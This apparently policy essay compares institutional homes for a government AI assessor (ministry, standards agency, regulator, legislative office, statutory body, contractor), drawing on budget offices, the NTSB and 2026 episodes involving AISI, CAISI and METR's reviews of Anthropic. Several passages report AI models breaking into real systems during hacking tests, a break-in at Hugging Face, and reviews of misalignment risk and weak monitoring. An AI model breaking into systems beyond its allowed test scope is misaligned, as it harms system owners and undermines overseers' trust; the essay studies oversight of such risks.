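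The 1974 law that created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives its director little protection. The leaders of the two chambers appoint the director for four years, without regard to party, and either chamber can dismiss the director by passing a resolution. Congress's need for CBO's work probably protects the office better. The same law requires a CBO cost estimate for almost every bill that a full committee approves, so Congress would struggle to apply its own budget rules without the office. An AI assessor could gain similar protection if ministers had to cite the current edition of its assessment whenever they restricted a model or told hospitals to change their defences.

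The UK Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which forecasts the public finances, has stronger formal protection, though the Treasury still pays for it. Under a 2011 law, the chancellor, who runs the Treasury, needs the consent of a House of Commons committee to appoint or dismiss the OBR's chair. The OBR decides how to do its work and has a right to any government information it reasonably needs. The law bars it from examining alternative policies, which keeps it out of some party arguments.

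A gap in this law showed in September 2022, when the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without an OBR forecast. The OBR had offered to prepare one, but he did not ask for it. The pound and government bonds then fell sharply, and the missing forecast was one of investors' worries. A 2024 law now lets the OBR produce a report unasked if the government announces very large measures without requesting one. An AI assessor needs the same right to start work without being asked, which OTA's staff never had.

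Statistical offices protect their figures by announcing release dates in advance. The UK's code of practice normally requires at least four weeks' notice, and American agencies publish a yearly timetable for the main economic indicators. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published weak job figures on the planned date and cut its estimates for the previous two months by 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. Future commissioners will know that the timetable protected the figures without protecting her job.

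The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, is the most like an AI tester of these bodies, because it needs evidence from private companies. It can compel them to hand that evidence over. Companies' engineers help gather the facts but take no part in the analysis. Courts cannot use the board's reports in claims for damages, which presumably makes companies somewhat more willing to cooperate. AI developers might talk more freely to a tester whose reports had the same protection.

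Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because the board's findings might embarrass other agencies. The board has five members with five-year terms, and no more than three can belong to one party. When it sends a budget request to the White House, it must send Congress a copy at the same time, and no other agency may insist on reviewing what it tells Congress. About six weeks after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, the board warned that the separation between helicopters and landing aircraft posed an "intolerable risk". It issued this warning before giving its conclusions about the cause, and an AI assessor could likewise issue an alert before a full review.

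By law, the president can dismiss an NTSB member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed the board's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 without publicly giving any of these reasons. The Supreme Court let several similar dismissals at other agencies stand that year while lawsuits continued. An assessor would therefore be unwise to rely only on its head's job security. Fixed publication dates and direct reporting to the legislature still offer some protection after the head has gone.

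### Two warnings from Washington

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which in January 2025 adopted a policy against suppressing, delaying or altering scientific findings for political purposes. According to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026), the department dropped that language in an unannounced revision dated 19 August 2026. It also removed a commitment to independent review of methods where appropriate.

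The day before, the department's Census Bureau had published an unsigned report about voting by non-citizens. NPR traced the report to a team with ties to a think tank that officials from Trump's first administration had founded. Robert Santos, a former director of the bureau, thought the department might have changed the policy to fit what it had just done. This is speculation, although the timing is suggestive. The department did not answer NPR's questions.

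The revised policy covers every agency in the department, including NIST and therefore CAISI. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a CAISI finding, but the centre has lost a written rule that its staff could have cited if someone tried. A separate federal regulation, based on a 2018 law, still requires statistical agencies to keep their data impartial and free from undue influence. NIST is not a statistical agency, so CAISI probably cannot rely on that regulation. The department can rewrite its own policy without Congress, so a ban on interference with AI assessments would be safer in a statute.

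Outside advisers were just as easy to remove. NPR's *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say* (2026) cites a count by the journal *Nature* that found the administration had ended more than 100 science-focused federal committees. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted 150 committees ended at science agencies in 2025 alone. A committee on long COVID was ended by email after a few months, before it had met.

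The White House told NPR that the committees were "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective". Some may have been, but officials did not explain individual decisions, so outsiders cannot check. A 1972 law regulates how such committees work, but it did not prevent these from being closed. If an AI assessor relies on outside experts to confirm alerts or review its methods, the legislature should establish them as a panel by law, as the EU did with its scientific panel.

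### What an outside reviewer can establish

A government could also have an outside organisation do the assessment or check it. METR has had several kinds of access to Anthropic, and its reviews show how much an outside review depends on the terms of access.

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models and keeps fuller versions private. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the private version of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. However, they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that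 its methods would detect a higher risk.

Reviewers who read the private version of Anthropic's report came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because the private version contained examples that the company had left out of the public one. A careful reader of the public report could not have reached that conclusion.

But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from a document that Anthropic had written. They could find weak arguments in it but had no independent way to discover what Anthropic had left out of both versions. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, though it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks.

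Anthropic announced better terms that month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team, and its criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require some redactions.

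On 5 November METR published two documents that drew on much more than a company report. The first covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August the company had told the public that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both descriptions are defensible, but they would give an official quite different impressions.

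The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), assessed what this meant for risk. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, a valuable right because readers at least know where evidence is missing. But METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts cannot check which is best.

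Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that confidential auditing is poorly suited to AI risk because the field lacks settled standards. An accountant can check a company's books against such standards, but nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Researchers would have to develop those standards by arguing over evidence, which they cannot do if only a few auditors see it. This objection applies less to hacking tests, where it is clear whether a model got into the network.

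The prospect of an outside review can also improve a company's own checks. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases where its models had broken into real systems, and in July it disclosed three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff later found a set of transcripts the search had missed while they were assembling material for METR, and that the set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident if it hadn't had to prepare the files for METR.

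Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time, and METR is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote in September, and METR's critical reviews that autumn are some evidence that these ties have not made it lenient. The reviews do not answer the objection about authority, because METR still has only the access that Anthropic chooses to give it.

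### Does independence cost access?

Developers might share less with an assessor that is free to publish embarrassing findings. If so, the assessor would have to choose between seeing the best models and publishing what it found.

The cases from 2026 give this claim little support. On 4 August AISI published its report on the July incident, which mostly involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by examining its model's behaviour, and its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as an independent report on AISI's website. AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 that autumn, but Anthropic had restricted that model to American organisations.

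METR's access to Anthropic also grew while METR was publishing criticism of the company. In March, Anthropic shared an unredacted report and other materials for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). But for its June test of Mythos 5, METR had only a programming interface and a little extra information. By October, six METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices. Other companies have also been willing to take part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally.

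These cases are weak evidence, partly because most involve one company that has campaigned for outside evaluation. Developers may also choose evaluators they expect to find reasonable, and nobody hears about the ones they turn away.

METR's experience suggests a different trade-off, between access and publication. Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's October review, which used a single document, but it redacted most of the best evidence from the November work, which used much more of the company's internal data. Companies will probably always want such redactions, since the most useful evidence about a frontier model is often valuable to competitors. An assessor should therefore negotiate early for the right to publish its conclusions and to disclose what it had to leave out.

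Independence has a clearer drawback when an assessor needs classified information. A non-profit or a legislature's office needs security clearances and approved buildings before an intelligence agency will share details of a weapon or a software flaw.

### Six places to put it

The table compares six possible locations for the assessor. Its entries are judgements, based partly on bodies that do other kinds of work. A statutory body at arm's length is one that a law creates and the government funds but does not direct.

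| Location | Unreleased models | Classified information | Speed | Pay | Publication | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry (AISI) | By agreement | Good | Fast | Below industry, with flexibility | Ministers could delay it | Depends on ministers |
| Standards agency (CAISSI) | By agreement | Good, through other agencies | Fast with existing tests | Government scale | Halted in 2026 | Agency is secure, unit less so |
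| Regulator (EU AI Office) | Can demand them, within legal limits | Limited | Slow so far | Too low, according to the code's drafters | Limited by confidentiality | Good, because the law needs it |
| Legislature's office (OTA, GAO) | Poor | Possible with clearances | Usually slow | Government scale | Good | Poor alone, better inside an auditor |
| Statutory body (OBR, NTSB) | Whatever the law provides | Whatever the law provides | Fast if it can start unasked | Law can allow more | Best | Good |
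| Outside contractor (METR, TAB) | By agreement | Poor without clearances | Fast | Most flexible | Depends on the contract | Depends on renewal |

A ministry is a good place to test models quickly. AISI's staff can brief officials privately and work with the National Cyber Security Centre on a response before publication. But the same ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain could delay an awkward report. AISI's account of its own failures in July counts in its favour, but ministers do not have to allow the next one.

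A standards agency has similar access and a better reputation for neutral measurement. Unlike a regulator, it cannot fine the companies it tests. But the White House easily intervened in CAISI in 2026, even though CAISI is part of NIST, which has existed since 1901. A respected parent agency gives a small unit little protection when senior officials take an interest in its subject.

A regulator can demand what other assessors have to request, but it also has a conflict of interest that they lack. If it has accepted a company's explanation of why a model is safe and a later test shows that the model is dangerous, the test also shows that the regulator was wrong. Congress had this kind of problem in mind when it took accident investigation away from the Department of Transportation.

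A legislature's office can publish freely but has no ready way to get access to an unreleased model. Even a legal power to demand information may not help much if the office never uses it. Blair told Statecraft that OTA had subpoena power but never used it. When an agency was slow to provide information, OTA asked the committee chairs on its board to help, and it usually got what it needed. A request from a committee chair might also work on an AI company, but perhaps less well than on an agency whose budget the chair influences.

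A statutory body scores best in the table largely because the legislature can write whatever the body needs into the law. Its main drawback is that it requires legislation, which neither Britain nor the United States has passed. An outside contractor is quicker to set up and can pay staff more, but it depends on its client to renew the contract. Germany's TAB has survived on contracts from parliament since 1990. If the client were a developer, the developer could end the contract when the findings became inconvenient.

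### Splitting the work

A government could divide the job between two bodies, because no single location does well on everything. One would sit inside government and test models, with access to secrets and to companies' unreleased models. The other, outside ministers' control, would have a legal right to see all the results and would report to the legislature on whether the published assessment reflected them fairly.

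METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private reports is a small example of this. An auditor could make the same comparison for a government tester without revealing anything dangerous. The auditor might report that the tester examined 14 models in a year and published results for six, and that two of the eight unpublished results contradicted a published conclusion. Legislators would then know they were missing something important and could ask for a private briefing.

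The second body need not be large. If a tester misreported ten of the 100 results it produced in a year, an auditor who checked 20 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. The same check would have only a 20% chance of catching a single suppressed result, so the auditor should also look at every result whose publication was delayed.

In the United States, GAO could do this work. The job requires looking backward, as auditors do, although that was one objection to giving GAO technology assessment. Blair told Statecraft that GAO and a revived OTA would achieve more together than either would alone. In Britain, Parliament could give the task to the National Audit Office, which already audits government departments on its behalf. The office would have to hire people who understand AI tests.

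Outside evaluators can also report directly to legislators. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) gave a subcommittee METR's account of the break-in at Hugging Face on 30 September, while CAISSI's public reports were still on hold. Such hearings are useful, but outside evaluators must be invited, and a non-profit has no right to see the government testers' findings.

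Other proposals divide the work differently. Under the Federation of American Scientists' plan, outsiders would check the NSA's tests through a process modelled on how the government already approves cloud services. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK's accreditation service to certify private testing firms that meet requirements AISI helps to set. This would add capacity that AISI needs. But if developers choose and pay the firms, certification alone will not make the firms independent.

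A divided design would give more people access to secrets, and qualified testers are so scarce that the auditor might recruit them from the body it audits. Opponents could also complain of duplication, as they did about the Office of Technology Assessment. The auditor need not delay results if it reviews them only after publication.

The testing body would still need some protection, because an auditor can expose interference only after it has happened. Britain could keep AISI in its ministry and borrow three rules from the OBR and the statistical offices: a committee's consent before the director is appointed or dismissed, release dates announced in advance, and the right to begin an assessment without being asked. Congress could do much the same for CAISI in the bill that would write its role into law. These changes would be less disruptive than moving either body, and both could keep their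 agreements with companies.

None of this would have stopped the White House from asking companies to withhold their models from AISI. To prevent that, Britain would need either a law making companies' access to its market depend on testing, or an agreement with the United States. Each government could promise to give the other notice and a reason before asking a company to suspend access, and to share a summary of its own test results during the suspension. A president could break that promise, but if it were kept, AISI would at least have something to show ministers while it waited for the model.
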